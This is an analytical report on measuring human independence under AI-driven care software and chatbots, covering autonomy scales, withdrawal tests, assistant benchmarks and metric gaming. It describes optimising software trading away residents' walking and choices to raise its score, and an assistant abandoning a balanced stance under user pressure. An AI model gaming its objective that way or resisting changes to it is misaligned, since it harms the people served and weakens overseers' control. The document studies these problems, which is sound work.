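Beacock and colleagues warn that such gains may be illusory or short-lived, but they couldn't check this because their study relied on what people said about themselves. They also recruited only daily users of chatbots, which excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after a serious error, so it is less surprising that errors didn't put the participants off. Google paid for the research, and several of the researchers worked there. The study is good evidence that dependence can feel like independence, and for a hedonist that feeling is itself a benefit. It doesn't show what users could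 do without the chatbot or how much power its owner has over them.

### Where the positions part

The invented residence would be unacceptable under all these positions if its residents were miserable. The positions differ when people are content, and the most important facts are then whether those people can go back, who controls the system and whether they chose to depend on it.

| Position | She can't regain the skill | Someone else controls the system | She chose to depend on it |
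|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarism | Bad if it makes her life go worse | Bad if the controller is likely to harm her | Some evidence that she benefits |
| Mill | Bad if she also stops using her judgement | Bad if it plans her life for her | Acceptable if she can still choose later |
| Pettit | Bad if it leaves her at someone's mercy | Bad if nothing checks their power | Doesn't make unchecked power harmless |
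| Independent living | Matters little if she has secure help | The main loss | Essential, and she must keep control |
| Mackenzie | Bad if she needs it to live by her values | Bad if it narrows her options or her standing | Counts for less if others taught her to defer |

Someone who uses satellite navigation is usually better off. She chose it, can switch it off, and could relearn her town in a few months. A warehouse picker who follows a scanner can't switch it off, though she could learn a new route quickly if her employer let her. Her main problem is a lack of control, so practising without the scanner would do little to help.

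People can also freely choose something that they can't later undo. Mill valued choice highly, but he thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all later use of it. Agreeing to a wheelchair is far less drastic, but a man of 84 who accepts one for the winter, meaning to walk again in spring, may find that he no longer can. He can make that choice for himself only if somebody tells him about this risk beforehand.

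## How can independence be measured?

Philosophers disagree about which kind of independence matters, and researchers' scales and questionnaires differ in the same way. A woman who employs her own carers gets a low score on a scale of what people do without help, but she may get the highest score on a question about how much control she has. An organisation needs to know which kind of independence it is tracking, who supplies the answers and what could make them misleading.

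### What people do without help

In 1963 the American physician Sidney Katz and colleagues published the Index of Independence in Activities of Daily Living. A nurse or carer records whether someone bathes, dresses, uses the toilet, gets in and out of bed, controls their bladder and bowels, and eats without help. Each task done without help earns one point, so scores run from 0 to 6. The index takes a few minutes to complete and doesn't depend on the person's mood or memory.

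The Katz index would have missed most of what happened in the invented residence. It counted people as independent in dressing only if they needed no supervision, so the 84-year-old man who buttoned his shirt with a carer standing by already scored zero for dressing, and his score would not change after the carer took over. Walking isn't one of the six tasks, so residents who could no longer walk to the dining room would lose no points as long as they could still get out of a chair. The Barthel index, published in 1965, gives up to 15 of its 100 points for walking about 50 yards, so it would probably show that loss.

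Katz also scored what people actually do, and so counted someone as dependent if she could wash herself but didn't. This can be useful, because the score drops as soon as staff take over a task, well before the person's ability fades. But the score doesn't show why it dropped, and a manager who takes the drop as a sign of frailty may order even more help.

### How much control people say they have

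The ICECAP-O is a questionnaire for people aged 65 and over that covers attachment, security, role, enjoyment and control. Its developers chose these five topics after interviewing older people in the United Kingdom about what mattered to them, according to the literature review *Applications of the Capability Approach in the Health Field*. For control, people choose one of four statements, ranging from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent".

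*Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) lists the value of each answer on the ICECAP-O questionnaire. The values come from older people, who read descriptions of lives and picked the best and worst feature of each. The total runs from 0 to 1. Being independent in "many things" adds 0.185 and in "a few things" 0.108, so a resident who drops from the first to the second loses 0.077. If she also goes from "some concern" about the future to none, she gains 0.113, and her total rises by 0.036 even though she is less independent. Anyone using the ICECAP-O to track independence should therefore report the independence answer separately.

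*ICECAP-O, the current state of play* (Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn, 2019) reviewed 46 studies and found that ICECAP-O scores were generally higher for people with better health and more physical independence, as researchers expected. But only two studies checked whether people give the same answers when asked again, and one found systematic disagreement on every question. Among frail older people in the Netherlands, scores followed mental health most closely over time. A resident's score might therefore rise because she feels less depressed, even if she is no freer.

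The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), developed in England for people who receive care, has a question about control that is closer to the ideas of the independent living movement. *Dutch translation and cross-cultural validation of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* reproduces its definition of control, which includes having the choice to "have things done for you". A woman who directs her own carers can therefore give the top answer, that she has as much control over her daily life as she wants. The question's weakness is that the man of 84 can also give this answer once he stops wanting to walk.

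*Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies* explains that in ASCOT's interview version, people also estimate how they would manage without the service, and researchers treat the difference between that estimate and their current situation as what the service adds. In *Validity and reliability of the Norwegian Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*, 68 per cent of nursing home residents expected to have no control over daily life without their care, compared with 38 per cent of people receiving care at home.

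Subtracting the control a resident expects without a service from the control she has with it can hide a loss of independence, or even reward a care home for causing one. Suppose a resident rates her control at 3 with the service, on a scale from 0 to 3, and expects 1 without it. The service appears to add 2. If ten weeks in a wheelchair lower both ratings by one, it still appears to add 2. If they lower only the second rating, because she now feels helpless without her carers, the service appears to have improved, adding 3.

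Many care home residents have dementia and can't complete a questionnaire, so studies might leave them out. To include them, Rand, Caiels and colleagues (2017) tested a version of the ASCOT questionnaire that a relative or care worker answers, described in *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*. In the English pilot behind *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life*, staff answered each question twice, first giving their own view of the resident's life and then what they thought the resident would say. A carer who considers the home's timetable sensible may give it a good score both times.

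### Freedom at work and reasons for acting

Questionnaires about work can separate kinds of freedom that a single question combines. In 1985 the psychologist James Breaugh published a scale that measures people's control over how they do their work, when they do it, and which criteria their employer uses to judge it. A bank employee who gained control over the order of her tasks but lost it over her daily quota would then score higher on timing and lower on criteria.

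When asked how much independence they have, workers compare their jobs with what they consider normal. A warehouse picker who has only ever followed a scanner's instructions may report a fair amount of freedom because she can choose when to drink water. Employers could check such answers against the software's records, for example by counting how often pickers leave the suggested route and how often a warning follows.

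The Relative Autonomy Index measures people's reasons for acting. The psychologists Richard Ryan and James Connell introduced it in 1989 in research with schoolchildren. In a version for household surveys, people rate from 1 to 4 how far they do something because others make them, because they want to avoid blame, and because they believe in it. Researchers multiply the three ratings by −2, −1 and 3 respectively and add the results, which gives a score between −9 and 9.

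Suppose the man of 84 uses the wheelchair mainly because the carers insist (4), partly to avoid their disapproval (2), and hardly at all because he thinks it right (1). His score is −8 − 2 + 3 = −7. A year later he agrees with the carers and answers 1, 1 and 4, so his score rises to 9, although he still isn't allowed to walk. The index is good at identifying people who have options but act under pressure, but it often misses people who have accepted having no options.

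| Instrument | What it records | Who answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz index | Six daily tasks done without help | A nurse or carer | Leaves out walking, and gives the same score for inability and lack of opportunity |
| ICECAP-O control question | How many things a person feels able to be independent in | The person, or staff on her behalf | Gains on other questions can hide a loss in the total |
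| ASCOT control question | Whether a person has as much control as she wants | The person, or staff or relatives on her behalf | Improves when she wants less |
| Job-autonomy scales | Freedom over methods, timing and criteria | The worker | Depends on what she considers normal |
| Relative Autonomy Index | Whether people act from pressure or conviction | The person | Improves when she comes to agree with a restriction |

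### Turning freedoms into a number

The ICECAP-O and ASCOT both draw on the capability approach, which Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed. For Sen, a capability is a real opportunity, with or without tools, to do or be something a person has reason to value. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that Nussbaum prefers one list of capabilities for everyone, while Sen thinks lists should suit the context.

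Opportunities are hard to observe. A resident who eats in her room every day may prefer it, or may have nowhere else to go. Researchers can ask her what she could do rather than what she does, but people often give the same answer to both questions. *Developing dimensions for a new preference-based quality of life instrument* describes a study of 943 relatives of meningitis patients in which the two answers matched in 86 per cent of responses. Perhaps most of these people were doing what they were able to do, or they found the distinction hard to apply.

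In 2012, the American government's aid agency and two research institutes launched the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, an example of a measure built from such questions. Interviewers ask women and men in farming households about ten indicators in five areas: production decisions, resources, income, leadership and time. A woman who leaves a farming decision to her husband can still count as having a say if she feels she could make it herself. The leadership questions cover whether she belongs to a group and can speak in public, so the index measures some of her power to change her circumstances as well as her personal choice.

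The index combines the answers with a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised for measuring poverty. Researchers choose a list of freedoms, decide what counts as lacking each one and give each a weight. They then add up the weights of the freedoms each person lacks, and anyone whose total reaches a threshold counts as disempowered. They multiply the share of people who are disempowered by the average share of freedoms those people lack.

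Suppose the invented residence now has 100 residents and an agreed list of ten equally important freedoms, such as choosing when to eat, going outdoors and refusing the wheelchair. A resident counts as disempowered if she lacks at least four. Forty residents are disempowered, lacking six freedoms on average, and the other 60 lack none. The shortfall is the share of residents who are disempowered multiplied by the average share of freedoms they lack, or 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

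| | Residents counted | Average share of freedoms they lack | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |
| One of the 40 loses two more | 40% | 60.5% | 0.242 |
| All 40 lose two more | 40% | 80% | 0.32 |
| Instead, each of the other 60 loses three | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |

A simple headcount stays at 40 per cent in every row, so a manager judged on it could take every remaining freedom from those 40 people without changing her figures. The Alkire-Foster index rises whenever one of them loses another freedom.

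The last row shows a weakness of the index. Sixty people have lost 180 freedoms between them, but none has reached the threshold, so the shortfall doesn't change. Lowering the threshold to a single freedom would raise the shortfall to 0.42. The threshold also gives managers a reason to favour borderline cases. Restoring one freedom to a resident who lacks exactly four removes all four from the calculation, while restoring one to a resident who lacks nine removes only one.

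### A routine withdrawal test

Measuring what people could do if the system stopped requires a withdrawal test, because a list of freedoms doesn't show it. The test needs a baseline measurement from before the software is introduced, since nobody can reconstruct one afterwards.

Each month, someone outside the residence could draw ten names at random from everyone living there, because staff might pick the strongest residents. Residents should agree beforehand to take part. Those who refuse or are too ill should stay in the results, recorded as "refused" or "too ill", because a test that drops the weakest people will appear to show improvement.

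A resident's ability to walk to the dining room might be tested safely with a physiotherapist at their side, a wheelchair just behind and permission to stop at any point. To test decision-making, staff can write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so the patient still benefits from both. Doctors can also work through recorded cases with known outcomes, but they may take less care when no patient depends on them, so these tests can understate their ability.

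The test also needs a comparison group, because very old people tend to weaken with or without the software. If the operator introduced the software in one wing at a time, in random order, the later wings could serve as a comparison. Suppose four of nine walkers can still reach the dining room in a wing with the software, and eight of nine can in a wing without it. The software may then account for four of the five losses in the wing that has it, although with so few people chance could explain part of the gap.

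Smaller changes take far more data to identify. To have an 80 per cent chance of identifying a drop in a doctor's detection rate from 28 to 22 per cent, about the size of the Polish result, researchers would need roughly 810 unassisted procedures in each period, so a single clinic may have to pool its results with others.

How often to test depends on how quickly the ability fades. Leg strength can decline within days, so monthly tests make sense in the residence, while a hospital might test diagnostic skill twice a year. Testing the same people very often would give them practice, which would be good for them but would make them unrepresentative of everyone else, so each round needs a new sample. Repeating some tests after people have been without the AI for several weeks also helps. If they recover quickly, they had probably stopped using a skill rather than lost it.

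Testing people without AI can cause extra errors. In the earlier hospital example, staff made errors in 2 per cent of decisions with AI and 12 per cent without it after their skill had faded. Withholding the AI from one decision in a hundred would cause about one extra error a day, or 365 a year. Running the test on only 20 days a year would cut this to about 20, and a second check by a pharmacist could catch most of those. The test causes the most extra errors where people have lost the most skill, so an organisation that finds it too dangerous to run has already learned that its staff depend on the AI.

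A withdrawal test measures only unaided ability. A woman who has never been able to walk will fail a walking test even though she has lost no independence. For her, a better test is whether she can still direct her carers when the software is off.

### Testing AI assistants with simulated users

Companies that make AI assistants can't easily test millions of users this way, so researchers have begun to test the assistants instead. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment. The researchers drew on theories of agency to choose six ways an assistant might support it, but they don't claim the list is complete.

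For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 imaginary user messages, and the researchers selected 500 varied ones. Another OpenAI model, o3, then graded each assistant's reply, deducting points from 10 for each fault. In one test, a statistics student wants help understanding why a number keeps falling, but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant that suggested a small experiment and asked guiding questions got 10, while one that explained the answer got 0.

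Sturgeon and colleagues evaluated 25 models released up to August 2025. The table shows scores out of 100 for one model from each developer.

| Behaviour | Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic) | GPT-5 Thinking (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Grok 4 (xAI) | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing information | 62 | 81 | 11 | 78 | 3 |
| Respects the user's unusual values | 35 | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
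| Corrects a factual mistake | 79 | 85 | 26 | 67 | 36 |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 58 | 44 | 50 | 14 | 47 |
| Helps the user learn | 62 | 33 | 48 | 32 | 24 |
| Declines to become a partner or adviser | 24 | 16 | 20 | 15 | 41 |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest at respecting unusual values, such as a strong preference for palindromes. Newer models didn't always score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 for keeping social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24.

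In a smaller check on nine models from 2026, two Claude models scored above 70 on average and the other seven between 31 and 44. Each model scored 6.5 to 21.1 points higher when given a general instruction to support the user's autonomy than when told to answer directly and avoid unnecessary caveats. A company that builds a service on one of these models could therefore weaken the model's support for users' agency by adding a sentence or two of instructions.

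People disagree considerably about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade some of the same replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while o3's agreement with the average of all of them was 0.58. o3 is therefore a reasonable guide to average opinion, but average opinion may be a poor guide for an expert who wants an immediate answer rather than clarifying questions.

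Each test consists of one message and one reply, so it can't show whether an assistant gives way when the user insists, or whether a user delegates a little more each month. No real person takes part either. The chatbot that gave hints to Turkish pupils would probably have scored well on helping users learn, yet the pupils who practised with it did no better in their own test than those without AI.

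### Longer conversations

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by simulating conversations of up to six turns. It converts 26 existing or newly submitted benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. An AI model played teenage and adult users and tried to get ten assistants to fail.

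The assistants showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning and skill development, at 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. On agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0 and 43.9 per cent. The assistants were also less likely to suggest small steps to try alone when the user was a teenager.

In one conversation, a user couldn't decide whether to relocate for a better job. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first helped him compare his options. When he grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, it told him to turn the offer down, then returned to discussing the trade-offs after he challenged it. A test with only one message would have recorded only the helpful beginning.

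The percentages estimate how assistants behave under pressure, not in everyday use. The simulated users had instructions to make the assistants fail, and reviewers rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often risky exchanges occur in real use, and found severe potential for disempowerment in well under 1 per cent of conversations.

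OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged the ImpactBench conversations. It was also one of the ten assistants tested, and it ranked second on both good and harmful behaviour. Outside experts agreed with its verdicts in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed, but a judge from a company with no model in the comparison would be more convincing.

### Does a flourishing score include independence?

Some researchers want to judge AI by whether it helps people flourish, meaning roughly that their lives go well in many respects. Flourishing covers far more than output, health and safety, but not necessarily independence. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark with seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability and faith. Gloo's *Flourishing AI* (2025), the developer's own page, reports that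 28 models averaged 60 per cent on 1,229 questions. An assistant could in principle do well on all seven dimensions while its users became less able to make decisions without it.

Experts at an October 2025 workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave independence more weight. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* reports that the 80 participants, from more than 40 institutions, identified 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity in three areas. One area covers reasoning and agency, including whether people can make informed decisions, and another covers learning and the loss of skills. The workshop led to ImpactBench.

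*Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023), a report published at California Polytechnic State University, starts from Nussbaum's and Sen's capabilities. An organisation selects the capabilities that fit the purpose of the field where it will use the AI, chooses measures for each, and records them on a "Human Impact Scorecard". A hospital could use the scorecard to compare two systems for detecting eye disease, one that misses more cases and another that raises more false alarms.

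The scorecard can include descriptions as well as numbers, so a loss that is hard to quantify can still appear. But whoever chooses the measures could leave independence out. A hospital's purpose is to treat illness, and a manager who takes that literally might include health but omit patients' ability to walk or to refuse treatment. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) calls for protection against unacceptable losses in any single dimension, which helps only if independence is one of the dimensions.

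### When is a measure good enough?

A usable measure of people's independence should fall when someone deliberately reduces their independence. Few ethics committees would let researchers take freedoms away from care home residents, but researchers could test whether the score rises when residents regain them. For example, a home with a fixed breakfast time could go back to flexible hours in half of its wings, chosen at random. Healthy volunteers could also live by the home's timetable for a fortnight to see whether their scores fall. If scores hardly change in either case, the measure is a poor one.

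The score also shouldn't recover just because people get used to their situation. Satisfaction surveys would probably fail this test, and so would ASCOT's control question and the Relative Autonomy Index from the examples above. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) found that 79 per cent of 1,025 Americans thought AI had influenced their lives positively. That figure could stay the same or rise while people became less able to manage without AI.

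Questions about facts are less vulnerable. An interviewer can ask a resident when she last chose her own mealtime, what happened the last time she said no, and who could change the timetable, then check her answers against the records. If the residence were scored this way on a list of freedoms, its score would drop in week four, when the open breakfast ended, and stay down. A withdrawal test would show a loss only after residents had weakened, but it would detect the decline even in those who had agreed to every change.

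Researchers can also check whether people's standards have shifted by asking them to rate imaginary people from short descriptions. In a 2004 study by the political scientist Gary King and colleagues, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The order reversed when the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same imaginary people. A care home could ask residents each year how much control a woman has if she eats when the staff tell her to. If residents rate her control higher each year while their ratings of their own control stay the same, they may have lost some control themselves.

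A good measure must rise when people really regain control. A man who can no longer dress himself may hire an assistant, decide when she comes, and go out more than before. His Katz score will stay low, but his score on a list of freedoms should rise. Researchers who dismissed every improvement as adaptation would miss this gain, so they need his own account as well as the facts of his situation.

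The benchmarks for AI assistants haven't yet passed either test, because they don't measure people. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education to find out what effects agency-supporting behaviour has. Such a trial could give pupils high-scoring or low-scoring assistants for a term, then compare how well the two groups work without any assistant.

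## How should independence be added to an evaluation?

Measuring independence doesn't protect it by itself. The council in the invented residence could file the results of a monthly walking test and keep renewing the contract because falls were down. Or it could make the results a fourth figure for the software to raise, which might help or do harm. Someone has to decide what goes into the software's score, what people check separately and what the software may not change.

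### Finding out what could be lost

The council could start by listing what people stand to lose, with those people's help. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, want the people most affected to help develop the indicators. They quote a question from an ethics toolkit for engineers about whose values the designers have "simply assumed, rather than actually consulted".

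The California State Assembly's slides *Algorithm Audits* (2025) suggest a grid with a row for each group of people and a column for each concern. In the residence, the groups would include residents, families, carers and kitchen staff, and they would not all agree. A daughter may want her father never to walk alone, while he wants to walk every day. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) warns that an indicator chosen as a compromise may be incoherent if nobody has dealt with the underlying conflict. It is therefore better to record the disagreement and settle it than to look for a measure that nobody objects to.

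The next step is to mark the goods that have no indicator, then ask which of them the software could trade away. A good is at risk if the software controls something that affects it, and if having less of that good would save money, save staff time or improve a figure the council counts. The table applies this test to the residence.

| Good | Indicator in use | Could the software trade it away? | Possible protection |
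|---|---|---|---|
| Not falling | Fall count | No, it is in the score | Checks of the incident notes |
| Walking to meals | None | Yes, wheelchairs reduce falls | A minimum number of offered walks for each resident |
| Choosing when to eat | None | Yes, one sitting saves kitchen hours | The residents' committee sets the hours |
| Refusing part of the care plan | None | Yes, refusals can raise costs or falls | A right to refuse without the manager's approval |
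| A view of the garden | None | No, the software doesn't allocate rooms | None for now |

The operator could also have the software use old records to plan a month without carrying out the plan. Residents and carers could then read the list of changes before any took effect. They would probably notice immediately that there was only one breakfast sitting.

Two of these protections have the advantage of not needing a metric. For example, a residents' committee can set breakfast hours without anyone having to score freedom of choice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with people responsible for ethics in technology firms. Their employers guided decisions with "North Star" metrics, usually measures of how much people used a product. In one case, any recommendation that would lower those metrics needed irrefutable quantitative evidence. Several interviewees were therefore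 trying to devise indicators of fairness or ethics, but this took time away from practices that were likely to help, and some of what they were trying to measure may not be measurable.

### Weights and floors

For goods that have a usable measure, the council could give independence some weight in the software's score, or it could set a floor, which is a minimum level that the software may not let independence fall below, whatever it would gain elsewhere.

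In the earlier model of the residence, the resource limit is 3x² + I² ≤ 100 and the true value is 3x + I. Suppose the software now maximises 3x + wI, where w is the weight on independence. At the highest score, a small amount of extra resources would raise the score equally whether it was used to increase x or I. Therefore 3/(6x) = w/(2I), so I = w × x.

| Protection | Each recorded good (x) | Independence (I) | True value (3x + I) |
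|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 4 | 7.2 | 19.2 |
| None | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Weight of 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| Weight of 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Weight of 2 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Floor of 8 | 3.5 | 8 | 18.4 |

Giving independence half the correct weight still leaves residents slightly better off than before the software arrived. Any weight between about 0.43 and 1.8 leaves them better off, so the council doesn't have to get it exactly right. But the council can set either the weight or the floor too high. A floor of 8 is above the level at which independence started, so the software has to take resources from health and safety to reach it, and residents end up worse off than before.

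A weight and a floor can give the same result in a normal year and different results in a bad one. Suppose the council cuts the limit from 100 to 64. With a weight of 1, all four goods fall to 4 and the true value is 16. With a floor of 5, independence stays where it is, the other goods fall to 3.6 and the true value is 15.8. The floor leaves residents slightly worse off overall, but it stops the operator from saving money by reducing their independence. That trade-off may be worthwhile for abilities that people can't get back, such as walking at 84. A weight suits things that the home can easily restore, such as a choice of puddings.

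A floor can become the level that everybody gets, because the software isn't rewarded for keeping anyone above the minimum. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect. English ambulance services, for example, had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tended to meet it but not exceed it. There were strong allegations that some services met it by moving depots from the countryside into towns, which would have left rural patients waiting longer. Similarly, if a care home's floor is an average of one walk a day per resident, the software can meet it by letting twenty strong residents walk twice a day and keeping the other twenty in their chairs. A floor therefore has to apply to each person, with exceptions for those who can't walk or don't want to.

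Raising the floor every year to match the latest results would discourage managers from doing better than they must. Soviet planners had this problem with factory directors. Bevan and Hood quote the saying that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

### When a bad measure is worse than none

The council might instead add a satisfaction survey, which is cheap and which the operator probably runs already. Suppose the survey score, S, has no value in itself and raising it uses the same resources as everything else. For example, carers might spend an hour before each survey reminding residents how much the home does for them. The limit becomes 3x² + S² + I² ≤ 100, and the software maximises 3x + S. It sets x and S to 5 each and leaves independence at 0. The true value is 15, compared with 17.3 if the council had added nothing. Residents still lose their independence,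 and they also lose some health and safety because resources went into raising the survey score.

This is the worst case, since real surveys usually reflect, at least partly, how much freedom people have. If real independence and flattery raise the score equally and use the same resources, the software divides those resources between them. Each good ends up at about 4.5 and the true value is 17.9, which is better than adding nothing but worse than before the software arrived. If flattery uses only half as much of the resource limit, the true value drops to 16.3. So the council should ask how easily someone could raise a measure without giving residents more freedom, as well as how closely the measure has followed independence in the past.

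Thomas and Uminsky describe how a convenient measure can mislead even when nobody tries to raise it. Researchers found that accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of stroke in patients' medical records. This was because the records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, not who had suffered one, and people who often saw doctors were more likely to be diagnosed with anything.

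### Indicators that the software doesn't receive

The council can also use an indicator that doesn't count toward the software's score. For example, it could pair each target with a figure that would get worse if the operator met the target in the wrong way. It could pair falls with the number of walks, and hospital admissions with serious illness among residents who stayed in the home.

Suppose residents made 1,400 walks in the four weeks before the home started using the software and 300 in the last four weeks. Falls dropped from 14 to 6, but falls per 1,000 walks doubled, from 10 to 20. Anyone who saw all of these figures would ask why residents were walking so much less. The ratio could mislead on its own, because a home could improve it by letting only its steadiest residents walk.

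Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several indicators and advise against combining them into a single score. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank measured performance over three time horizons. Doing the same would suit the residence, where the harm from the wheelchairs took longer to appear than the benefits. In the early 2000s, the English health service did use a single score, combining about 50 kinds of targets into one star rating for each organisation. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' star ratings and the quality of their adult intensive care.

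A further step is to have an outsider measure independence and the operator withhold the results from the software, so that the software can't learn to raise the figure without helping residents. The manager could still game the indicator. To prevent this, Manheim suggests keeping indicators secret, choosing them at random, or choosing them after the period they cover. He notes that all three can seem unfair and damage trust. For example, an operator could lose its contract over a standard it didn't know about.

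A lottery avoids some of this unfairness. The council could publish a list of twelve freedoms that matter, explain how it measures each, and draw three at random after each quarter ends. The operator would know the rules in advance but not which three freedoms would be drawn. Bevan and Hood defend this kind of uncertainty by comparing it to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

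An operator can end up tuning the software to a withheld indicator. This happens over a year or two if the operator adjusts the software after every poor audit result and keeps the adjustments that precede a better one. The remedy is to change some of the audit's questions and tests regularly, although this makes results harder to compare from year to year.

### Looking beyond the figures

None of these methods will detect a loss that nobody thought to put on the list. Thomas and Uminsky therefore want organisations to combine numbers with people's own accounts. They quote Chris Wiggins, a data scientist at Columbia University, who argues that designers can't predict everything users will experience, and so can't know in advance what to measure.

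The residence already has some useful records, because carers have to enter a reason whenever they want to depart from the care plan. A reviewer could read a month of these entries, along with the manager's refusals. The case of the 84-year-old man would appear in the records for week ten. The reviewer could then talk to him and to his carer without the manager in the room. Bevan and Hood mention research on nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip-off from a member of staff. A few conversations can't show how common a problem is, but the council can use them to decide what to measure next.

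Thomas and Uminsky (2022) added audits of algorithms by outsiders to their recommendations when their paper appeared in *Patterns*. The English health service shows why outsiders matter. Bevan and Hood report that nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, and that five of the cases came to light only after outside pressure. Later spot checks found reporting errors at 19 of 41 organisations. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government had little reason to look because it wanted to announce success.

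In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues argue that policies on algorithms have neglected what other fields know about involving third parties effectively. At the residence, an auditor would need at least access to the building, the software's records and the residents, and should not depend on the operator for the next contract. She would also have to check more than whether the figures were accurate, because the residence's figures were accurate all along. Auditors' own indicators can also mislead them. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, an industry case study, recommends that auditors use indicators but warns that Goodhart's law applies to those indicators.

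### How often to change the score

Even if the council can give the software only three figures at a time, it could still protect a fourth good by changing which three it gives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which this works.

Their Theorem 3, which explained the early gains in the residence, guarantees improvement only near the starting point and only while the score includes the goods with the highest sensitivity. As the recorded goods rise, their sensitivity falls, so the council eventually needs a different score.

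Proposition 4 shows how often the council has to check. If the software changes the world more slowly than ε and the council reviews the score every δ, the world changes by less than ε × δ between reviews. As long as that change stays within the region where Theorem 3 holds, residents gain throughout. The council can keep the change small enough by reviewing more often or by making the software work more slowly.

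Suppose that x starts at 4 in the residence and the software raises it by 0.25 a month. A council that reviews every month sees x reach 5 after four months. All four goods are then equally sensitive, so the council stops the software at the best point, with a true value of 20. A council that reviews every three months finds x at 4.75 on its first visit and rightly lets the software continue. By its second visit, x is 5.5 and the true value has fallen to 19.5. A council that waits a year finds no independence left and a true value of 17.3.

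The council in the second case can recover by following the same rule. Independence now has the highest sensitivity, at 0.16 compared with 0.09 for the others, so the software should raise independence alone until the four are level again. But the model assumes that the software can return whatever it has taken. The software can give back the breakfast hours, but the residents' legs may not recover. Regular reviews therefore suit reversible losses, while floors are safer for the rest.

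Even if the council changes the score, it still has to measure independence, because reviewers need to know how much is left even while the score omits it. Somebody must also have the power to change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the system must not hinder people's ability to adjust its objective, but nobody in the residence could even alter the timetable.

### Does every new indicator become a target?

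Sceptics may object that this only postpones the problem, because managers will game independence once it counts towards the contract, as they game everything else. English hospital waiting times are a good test of how much damage gaming does, because the government put managers under extreme pressure and researchers have studied the results from both sides.

From 2001, managers could lose their jobs over poor star ratings, and the government published the ratings to shame the worst performers. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004, although more people were using the departments. Waits for planned admissions also fell. By March 2003 hardly anyone in England was officially waiting more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no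 star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of patients on the lists, respectively, were waiting that long.

Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of this was gaming. Hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when the government was measuring waits. Some kept patients in ambulances until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours, or put trolleys in hallways and classed them as beds. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

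Patients' own reports suggest that the improvement was exaggerated but partly real. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. The survey figure was still up from 69 per cent two years earlier, though the two surveys may not have covered exactly comparable patients. A separate indicator makes this kind of check possible.

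*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses the unusual number of patients who left just before the four-hour limit to estimate what would have happened without it. Bevan and Hood had listed the same cluster of departures as a sign of gaming. Gruber and colleagues found that the limit shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers reported that mortality fell most among groups whose waits fell most, not among those with the largest rise in admissions. This suggests that shorter waits reduced mortality, but the researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal.

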